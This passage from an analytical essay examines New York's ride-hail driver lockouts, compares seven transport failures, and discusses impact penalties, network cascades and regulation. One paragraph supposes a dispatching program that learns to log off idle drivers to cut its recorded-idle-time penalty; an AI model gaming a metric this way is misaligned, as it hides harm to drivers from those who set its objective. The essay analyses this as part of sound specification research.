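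The commission couldn't measure how long drivers were locked out, because its rules did not require companies to report drivers' failed attempts to log in. The union pointed this out in comments published in the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Proposed Rules* (2025). It gave the example of a driver who has to spend 12 hours on the street to get six hours of trips, because the app is closed for two of them. The official record would include only ten of those hours, so the driver would appear busy 60% of the time instead of 50%.

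Estimates of lost income vary widely. Some drivers told Bloomberg that their wages had fallen by as much as half, while the union put the loss at $5,000 to $8,000 a year, according to Brooklyn Eagle (2024). The union's figure seems plausible as the value of the pay rise the companies were trying to avoid. Full-time drivers had median earnings of $63,000 before taxes and expenses in 2024, by the commission's figures, and a 9.4% rise on that would be about $5,900.

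Uber said that drivers on average took home more, spent more time online and did more trips during the lockouts than a year earlier (News 12's *Bronx rideshare drivers continue to deal with lockouts*). That could be true even if many drivers suffered, because an average can rise while some people lose heavily, and time online excludes the hours when a driver was locked out. Still, the commission's later figures for median weekly earnings show no general collapse, so losing half one's income was probably far from typical.

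### Did the formula force them to do it?

An Uber spokesperson agreed that the lockouts were "horrible" but said the pay rule forced the company either to limit access when demand was low or to remove some drivers permanently. Lyft said it used lockouts nowhere else, which supports the claim that the formula caused them.

But the companies could also have paid the higher rate. Lyft argued that higher pay would raise fares and reduce demand, leaving too many drivers for the remaining trips. That could become a cycle, since more idle time would raise the required pay again. The commission answered that it had heard such warnings for almost seven years without sufficient evidence that they had come true.

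Uber had a stronger complaint about the industry-wide rate. Its representative, Josh Gold, told the City Council that a company with busy drivers might have to lock some out because its competitor's drivers were idle (citymeetings.nyc's *Driver lockouts and TLC's utilization rule* (2024)). For example, if Lyft had 30% of all logged-in hours and a rate of 45%, Uber would need a rate of 56.4% to bring the industry up to 53%. A separate rate for each company would remove that problem, though each company would still gain by hiding its own idle time.

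The two sides disagree about who created the surplus of drivers. According to Do, the companies added new drivers and then locked them out. Uber said it had kept a waiting list since January 2024 and strictly limited new drivers. The city also contributed to the surplus. By the union's account, a temporary exemption for electric cars added about 10,000 vehicles, and the number of active cars reached a record in May 2024, the month the lockouts began.

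Uber also argued that the commission had expected restrictions on access from the start. This is partly right. The 2018 study anticipated limits on new drivers, and both companies had used lockouts in 2019, so the commission knew about the danger when it set the 53% threshold. But the quoted passage from the study does not mention removing drivers mid-shift.

Lockouts may help drivers in some markets. In a simulation, *Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets* (2025) found that, under a moderate minimum wage, lockouts raised drivers' income by 15%, to about €14.20 an hour. With access restricted, companies could keep fares higher without attracting more drivers. In practice, the benefit would depend on what drivers do when they are shut out. Drivers who know about a lockout in advance can take other work, but many in New York spent the time driving around and refreshing the app.

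### The rules of 2025

The commission changed the formula in June 2025, with effect from 1 August, according to Gothamist's *NYC bans Uber and Lyft from randomly barring drivers from working* (2025). It now divides the payment for time by 53.3% and the payment for distance by 68.5%, the share of drivers' miles travelled with a passenger. Both figures come from the 12 months before the lockouts. They no longer change automatically each year, so the commission has to make a new rule to change them.

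The base rates also changed, and the minimum pay for a 30-minute trip of 7.5 miles rose by about 5%, to $29.07. The payment per minute rose by about 13% from 2024, while the payment per mile fell from about $1.36 to $1.24.

Companies can still lock drivers out, but they must give 72 hours' notice. After a driver logs in, the company must keep the app open to that driver for 16 hours, with exceptions such as misconduct and legal limits on driving time. Each violation carries a $500 fine, so a company that locks out 1,000 drivers without notice could be fined $500,000. Companies must also report when and why they make a driver unavailable, and "supply management" is now one of the reasons they have to record.

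Fixing the utilisation rate removes most of the companies' incentive both to hide idle time and to avoid causing it. If drivers' true utilisation fell from 53.3% to 50%, the companies would pay the same for each trip and drivers would earn about 6% less per hour. The union warned that companies might sign up too many drivers again. Uber worried that, under the 16-hour rule, drivers could stay logged in with no intention of working, which would lower the recorded rate and push the commission towards another pay rise. The rule limits this by allowing companies to remove drivers who turn down too many trips.

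### After the new rules

It is unclear how well the rules have worked. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026) contains no count of lockouts since August 2025. The report gives drivers' median gross weekly earnings as $1,100 to $1,400, similar to levels since 2021, with a modest recent rise. The commission raised minimum rates by another 3.36% in March 2026 to match inflation.

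Ride-hailing trips rose by 4.9% in the year to December 2025, while the number of licensed for-hire vehicles fell slightly. Drivers were probably busier, so the pressure for lockouts would have fallen even under the old rule. In August 2026, a driver of a wheelchair-accessible car complained of "platform lock-outs" in a public comment to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (2026), but one comment is weak evidence that the practice has returned.

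The current legal fight is over a law that restricts the permanent removal of drivers. Uber and Lyft sued the city to block it (BNN Bloomberg's *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law*, 2026). A court blocked the law, and unions have asked an appeals court to revive it (Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*).

### Recorded waiting and real waiting

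An AUP penalty, which detects impact through auxiliary goals, has a similar weakness if those goals cover only part of what matters. Suppose a dispatching program has ten auxiliary goals, each worth 10, one for reaching riders promptly in each of ten districts. On a quiet afternoon it can lock out 20 drivers without slowing any pickup, so the penalty is zero. If the program also had a goal worth 10 for each of those drivers to earn a normal day's income, and the lockout reduced each of these to 8, the scaled penalty would be 40/300.

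Random goals might not fill the gap because, as at Southwest, they can involve only what the program represents. If its data cover only logged-in drivers, a random goal might reflect a smaller fleet but not the locked-out drivers waiting in parked cars.

The union proposed a more direct remedy, counting all the time drivers were trying to work, whether or not the company let them. In the earlier table, that would put the recorded rate back at 52% and next year's pay at $19.23. The companies could supply the data, since they used their apps to lock drivers out. But drivers who didn't want to work could then lower the rate by repeatedly trying to log in, so the commission would need a way to check that drivers were available.

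The comparison with AUP fails in one important respect, because impact measures are meant for overlooked harms and nobody overlooked this one. The apps enforced the lockouts, but managers chose the policy, defended it in public and negotiated its end with the city. Better auxiliary goals would not have stopped the managers, because they would have had to choose goals that penalized their own policy.

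Software could still find the same loophole without any such intention. If a company penalised its dispatching program for recorded idle time and allowed it to log drivers off, a thorough search would soon find that logging off an idle driver reduces the penalty without lowering the program's score in any other way.

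## What the seven cases share and where they differ

The last column of the table gives the method most likely to have raised a warning, whether or not anyone would have acted on it.

| Case | Aim | Left out | Who knew beforehand | Role of software | Best chance of a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest, 2022 | Few cancellations and long delays | Whether each remaining flight had a crew | Managers, from a similar failure in 2021 | Advised on cancellations, repaired crew schedules | AUP with crewed flights as goals, while the records were accurate |
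| IndiGo, 2025 | Full use of crews and aircraft | Reserve crews and recovery time | Managers knew the new rules but misjudged their effect | Unclear, but may have built the rosters | A count of spare captains under the new rules |
| United 3411, 2017 | Seats for a crew at low cost | What each passenger would lose | Staff knew about bumping, but nobody planned to use force | Ranked the passengers | Asking passengers for their price |
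| English timetable, 2018 | More trains by a fixed date | Drivers trained for the new routes | Network Rail and the operators, in part | Very little | Recoverable robustness, with a second timetable ready |
| Indian Railways, 2016 | Revenue | Lost trips | The Railway Board, from earlier schemes | Looked up the fare | Regular review of the objective |
| Surge pricing | Balance between requests and drivers | Drivers' tactics, and riders in danger | Drivers knew the trick, and Uber knew about emergencies | Set fares without approval | No reliable method |
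| New York lockouts, 2024 | Lower minimum pay | Waiting outside the app | The companies and the city | Enforced the managers' policy | AUP with drivers' incomes as goals, though nobody needed the warning |

In at least five of the seven cases, someone in charge had seen the harm, or one much like it, before it happened. Harms that nobody has thought of, which impact measures are meant to catch, are therefore rare in this group. But these are famous failures, and most led to inquiries into who should have known, so the table would not include a harm that nobody foresaw and nobody investigated.

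### Were these failures of optimisation?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem requires a thorough search, a shared resource and an objective that omits something valuable. IndiGo's rosters and New York's lockouts fit fairly well, although managers may have done much of the searching. Southwest fits in part, because its dispatchers judged cancellations without accounting for crews. In surge pricing, the drivers did the searching, looking for ways to profit from Uber's rule. The other three cases fit badly, because United's program sorted a list, Indian Railways' system looked up prices, and the English planners had no time to optimise.

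A simpler explanation is that managers spent too little on staff, tools and planning. The best evidence comes from companies that faced the same conditions and did better. When Southwest's operations broke down in October 2021, it cancelled about twice as many flights over three days as all other US airlines combined, according to Fortune (2021). Other airlines also coped better than Southwest with the December 2022 storm, including some that used the same crew software. The official inquiry into IndiGo also blamed its managers, according to News On AIR (2026).

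The two explanations call for different fixes. If Southwest's dispatching program had counted uncrewed flights, it might have prevented some of the damage with the same staff. IndiGo had too few captains, so a better objective could only have led to a schedule with fewer flights, and managers would have had to accept the lost revenue.

A useful test of the optimisation explanation is whether a complete objective in the software would have prevented most of the harm with the same managers, staff and budget. The answer is a partial yes for Southwest, IndiGo and surge pricing, and a clear yes for none of the seven cases. The test is limited to the software's objective because if a manager's budget target also counted as an incomplete objective, every underfunded department would be an optimisation failure and no evidence could count against the explanation.

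The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a third explanation after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that a serious accident will happen sooner or later, however hard people try to prevent it, in any system that is both complex (its parts interact in ways nobody expected) and tightly coupled (there is little slack and no time to pause). He called such accidents "normal" for this reason. The encyclopaedia entry *Accidents, Normal* explains that four failures combined at Three Mile Island, and that operators could easily have handled any of them alone. It includes air transport among complex, tightly coupled systems.

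In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) counts an accident as normal only if everyone tried very hard to be safe and an unexpected combination of failures defeated them. He says the Fukushima nuclear disaster fails this test because the plant's owner had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. In his view, complexity and coupling made that disaster worse, but management caused it. Southwest looks like a good example of a normal accident because its own cancellations undid its new crew plans, but it would also have to meet Perrow's test.

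Southwest, IndiGo and the English timetable fail the same test. *Complexity of increasing knowledge flows*, a commentary on the Southwest crisis, also states that the airline's weak point was known.

Hindsight can make this verdict too easy. *Accidents, Normal* describes a chemical plant in West Virginia that US safety inspectors declared very safe shortly before an accident and afterwards called an accident waiting to happen. It also argues that investigators blame whatever conditions they find at the site of an accident, without checking plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Comparing Southwest with the other airlines provides such a check, and supports the case against its management. IndiGo's smaller Indian rivals are a weaker comparison because they did not have its network or its winter expansion.

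### How much follows from the network?

If cascades follow from the way a transport network connects its parts, a better objective might make little difference. Dekker and Panja (2021), in *Cascading dominates large-scale disruptions in transport over complex networks*, tested how delays spread on the Dutch railways by modelling train services, the physical trains and their crews together. In the model, a departure has to wait for whatever is holding it up most:

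departure delay = the largest value of (delay of each input − its buffer), or 0 if none is positive

Suppose a service is running 30 seconds late with no buffer. One of its train units is 300 seconds late with a buffer of 120, and its two crew members are 720 and 540 seconds late, each with a buffer of 600. After subtracting the buffers, the four delays are 30, 180, 120 and 0 seconds. The service leaves 180 seconds late, the largest of the four.

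Dekker and Panja then traced what would happen if a particular train from Nijmegen to Alkmaar ran late. The schedule absorbs any delay shorter than 23 minutes. At 23 minutes, the train unit is late for its next service. From 38 minutes, the delays passed on to other services add up to more than the original one, and they keep growing almost exponentially. If planners cut every buffer by ten minutes, the spread would begin at 13 minutes, even with the same tracks and routes.

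Crews were essential to the model. On the evening of a blizzard in December 2017, versions without crews predicted that delays would soon subside. The version with crews followed the actual increase for the first 90 to 120 minutes but later overestimated delays, probably because dispatchers were cancelling trains and reassigning people.

Salvaña, Bolingot and Tangonan (2025) make a stronger claim about structure in *A Self-Organized Criticality Model of Extreme Events and Cascading Disasters*. They compare the US air network to a sandpile, where grains build up until the slope is so steep that one more can set off an avalanche of any size. In their simulation, stress builds up at airports, and an airport that reaches its limit fails and passes a share of its stress to connected airports. They conclude that large cascades are now features of the system and not preventable anomalies.

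Their own results leave more room for prevention than that. When a failed airport passes on 75% of its stress, the chance of a large cascade is 7.7% in a point-to-point network, 6.4% in a hub network, and 2.0% in a network divided into regional clusters. When it passes on 99%, the chance exceeds 56% in all three. At 75%, the type of network changes the risk by a factor of about four, while raising the share to 99% increases the risk at least sevenfold in every network. The stress that is not passed on works much like slack, which planners can choose to keep. The simulation also doesn't support the idea that Southwest would have been safe with a hub network, though hub networks did somewhat better than point-to-point ones.

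The evidence that real airlines behave like a sandpile is weak. Salvaña and colleagues plotted the number of disrupted airports on logarithmic scales and found a nearly straight line, which sandpile models predict, but other distributions can look almost as straight. A large storm can also disrupt many airports at once without any cascade between them. Some of their projections can't be right. Salvaña and colleagues assume 80,000 disrupted passengers per airport and describe outages that affect a billion people, which would take 12,500 airports. A billion is also more than the nearly 900 million passengers US civil aviation carried in all of 2018, according to Kim, Diggans and Radicchi (2025), in *Modeling resource consumption in the US air transportation system via minimum-cost percolation*.

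Other railway research attributes large disruptions to a combination of causes. *Complex delay dynamics on railway networks* (2017) attributes them to local delays with causes outside the system and to the spread of those delays between trains. *Systemic collapse emergence from climate-induced perturbations in transportation networks* (2026), which studies the effects of rain on Italian and Chinese railways, attributes delays to both local conditions and network layout.

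Bad information can also keep a disruption going after its physical cause has gone. *A next step in disruption management* (Dekker, van Lieshout and colleagues, 2021) describes a power cut in Amsterdam in January 2017 that ended at 7:15 am. Incorrect data in the railway's systems held up trains until after 10 am, and regular service did not fully return until 9 pm. As at Southwest, staff had to work out where everything was before they could use it.

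The network therefore explains how a small shortage can become a large failure, but not why planners left so little slack. A spare crew in a tightly connected system protects many later services, so an objective that gives spare crews no value does more harm there than in a system where delays stay local.

### Would the warnings have been usable?

Lindner and colleagues attribute the difficulties with impact measures to the choice of baseline, measure and weight. Each of these choices would have caused trouble in these cases.

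The choice of baseline decided whether a penalty would have favoured or opposed IndiGo's fragile roster. The penalty also depends on what the system is assumed to do after the action it is considering. Lindner and colleagues point out that a common method simulates the action and then assumes that the system does nothing more. A robot deciding whether to jump would have to ignore its landing, and an airline program deciding whether to send a crew to Denver would have to assume that it could never give them a flight home. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the system's actual plan instead, which would work better for airlines, but the result would be only as good as the plan.

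A measure of side effects has to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant that is penalized for every kilogram of waste. The penalty may favor a process that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of oxygen, and changing its size won't fix that. Counting disrupted passengers has the same flaw, as Flight 3411 showed.

Crew scheduling also has a problem that Lindner and colleagues associate with chaotic environments, where ordinary actions have large and unpredictable effects. Swapping two crews at six in the morning may change which crew members are in which cities all evening, even though every flight still leaves on time. A measure that tracks individuals would penalise almost any assignment. Naiff and Goel argue that only predictable effects should count. An airline could apply this by measuring the chance that each evening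 flight has a legal crew, whoever is in it.

Finally, the range of useful weights can be narrow, as in the earlier reserve-crew example, where it ran only from 6 to 27. A designer who started at 50, found the program too cautious and divided by ten would get a weight of 5, which offers no protection. Lindner and colleagues warn that starting high and reducing the weight can skip the useful range. They recommend testing on past data and on deliberately extreme inputs, which an airline could do with records of old storms.

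They also suggest asking a person when the penalty is high, instead of changing the decision automatically. This avoids some of the problems with weights, but the person then has to deal with false alarms.

Suppose a program checks a transport system every morning, catching 90% of bad days and raising a false alarm on 10% of the others. Those rates are invented, but the first two frequencies in the table come from the Dutch railways. Dekker and Panja report 29 strongly disrupted days in the year to June 2018. Dekker and colleagues estimate that extreme weather led to about ten "out-of-control" situations between 2009 and 2012. In these situations, dispatchers lost track of the system and stopped all trains in a large area.

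| Event | Bad days a year | Real alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disrupted day | 29 | 26 | 34 | 44% |
| Out-of-control situation | 2.5 | 2.3 | 36 | 6% |
| Collapse that happens once in ten years | 0.1 | 0.09 | 36 | 0.2% |

The same detector is fairly useful for ordinary bad days but nearly useless for a collapse like Southwest's, because few dispatchers would still take it seriously after 400 false alarms.

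How accurate a detector must be depends on how disruptive the response is. When the Dutch railways expect extreme weather, they can switch to a reduced timetable that cancels about 20% of trains nationally and 50% in the crowded west. They decide from the forecast, so they sometimes cancel those trains unnecessarily. If an out-of-control situation would stop every train for a day, and the reduced timetable would always prevent it, switching is worthwhile only when at least one alarm in five is real. A rate of 6% is too low, and to reach one in five the detector would have to raise false alarms on no more than about 2.5% of ordinary days, or nine a year. The calculation also omits a drawback that a Dutch government and industry report identified after the winter of 2012. Special timetables deprive dispatchers of the routine they rely on, which may make a bad day harder to manage.

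A less reliable alarm can be worth acting on if the response is cheaper. Putting extra crew schedulers on call, for example, costs much less than cancelling a fifth of all trains. But the alarm must also come early enough for the response, and Dekker and Panja's model can predict disruptions only 30 to 60 minutes ahead. That may be enough time to hold a train or reassign a driver, but not to train a new driver.

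There is less evidence for airlines. Dawson and colleagues tested their method as a failure detector on drone and seismic data but had too little airline data to do the same for Southwest. The method also gives no probability of failure, so an airline could not use it directly to decide when a precaution is worth its cost.

False alarms matter much less when a warning about a plan comes months in advance, because managers can check it before changing anything. Counting IndiGo's captains in October, or Northern's qualified drivers, would not have required a weather forecast. Warnings of a shortage based on these two counts would have been the most usable, and fairly simple calculations could have produced them with the right data.

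### Would the operator have acted?

Southwest and Network Rail both had warnings, but these were not enough to prevent the problems. A company may fail to act on a warning because it misjudges a danger to itself or because other people will bear most of the harm, and these two causes need different remedies.

Southwest mostly misjudged a danger to itself. Its after-tax loss was about $310 for each person whose trip it disrupted, so it had a strong financial reason to prevent the collapse. United also gained nothing from the forced removal of David Dao. In these cases, better forecasts and safer software would have served the company's interests.

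In New York, drivers were not paid for waiting, and Uber and Lyft would have paid more if the official record had included that time. Indian Railways earned more while some passengers lost trips. IndiGo falls somewhere in between, since it lost sales and reputation but was fined only about $8 per affected passenger.

*Accidents, Normal* calls this shifting of costs the "socialization of risk" and gives the example of a large reinsurance company that was making more money by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring property carefully. The company hired more traders, cut its property inspectors and accepted riskier buildings. More fires and explosions followed, but its trading profits more than covered the claims, and the public bore the rest of the harm.

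An airline may spend too little on slack if others bear part of the harm from a collapse. In an invented example, extra reserve crews cost an airline $30 million a year and remove a one-in-ten annual chance of a collapse that would do $800 million of harm. The reserves prevent an average of $80 million of harm a year, so they are worth buying overall. But if the airline bears only a quarter of the harm, they save it just $20 million a year, and it does better without them. A more accurate forecast would not change its decision, because the reserves pay for themselves only if the airline bears at least 37.5% of the harm.

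Governments can change that calculation in several ways.

| Instrument | Who decides how much the harm counts | Does it cover harms that nobody listed? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | A court or regulator, afterwards | Often | Passengers seldom sue over small losses |
| Fixed compensation | A regulator, in advance | No | Companies can shift harm into categories that pay nothing |
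| Slack requirement | A regulator, in advance | Yes, if the slack can absorb them | A crude count can approve a fragile plan |
| Technical penalty | Usually the operator | Sometimes | The operator can set the weight to zero |

Liability doesn't require anyone to list the harms in advance, an advantage that impact measures were also meant to have. A company that must pay for whatever damage it causes has a reason to look for new dangers, but only if the payment is large enough and likely enough to matter. Southwest underprepared despite facing an after-tax loss of $310 a passenger, so liability alone may not be enough when managers underestimate a rare event.

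Fixed compensation lets planners include harm to passengers in the software's objective. In the earlier fog example, the program left out the standby crew because its objective didn't include the cost of strandings. If the law required the airline to pay each stranded passenger a fixed sum, planners could multiply that sum by the expected number of strandings and add the result to the cost of each roster. The software would then keep more slack because that would lower the total cost, and planners wouldn't need a general measure of impact. Gaps in the rules would still weaken the incentive. The US exemption for switching to a smaller plane, for example, gives airlines little reason to keep a larger spare.

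A slack requirement works even if nobody can put a price on the harm. India's government told IndiGo to add reserve crews, according to a reply published by the Parliament of India. The hard part is choosing what to count. IndiGo's surplus of pilots in January 2026 was 7.2% overall, but 5.3% for captains and 9.3% for first officers, by the figures in New Kerala's *IndiGo Assures DGCA*. A rule based on total pilots would count spare first officers as cover for captains, even though first officers can't replace captains. Northern had a similar problem with drivers who did not know the routes. A useful requirement would have to count the people qualified for each job at the places and times the plan needs them.

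Requiring every company to keep its own reserves can also be wasteful, since rivals may have empty seats. Kim and colleagues simulated a day without any of Delta's flights. If the remaining US airlines cooperated fully, the system could serve 33% more demand than with no cooperation, but only 4% more than with the partnerships airlines already have. The model includes seats but not crews, so even 4% may be optimistic. A shared reserve would help least in a storm that affects every airline at once.

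A regulator can require slack and add a financial incentive, as India's did with IndiGo's bank guarantee. The Siasat Daily's *2025 IndiGo crisis* reports that the airline has nine months to have its digital and resilience upgrades accepted, and that one portion of the guarantee depends on sustained compliance under board oversight. This gives IndiGo a reason to keep its promises after public attention fades. The incentive works only if the regulator can tell a safe roster from a fragile one.

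A technical penalty can't provide the motive, because the company usually sets the penalty's weight and chooses the goals it protects. A regulator could require a penalty, but checking a weight inside private software would be harder than counting captains or cancelled flights. Unlike the other instruments, a penalty can influence thousands of small decisions before any harm occurs. An airline that already pays for stranded passengers could use one to protect its last reserve crew at each base, but a company that profits from unpaid waiting has no reason to use one.
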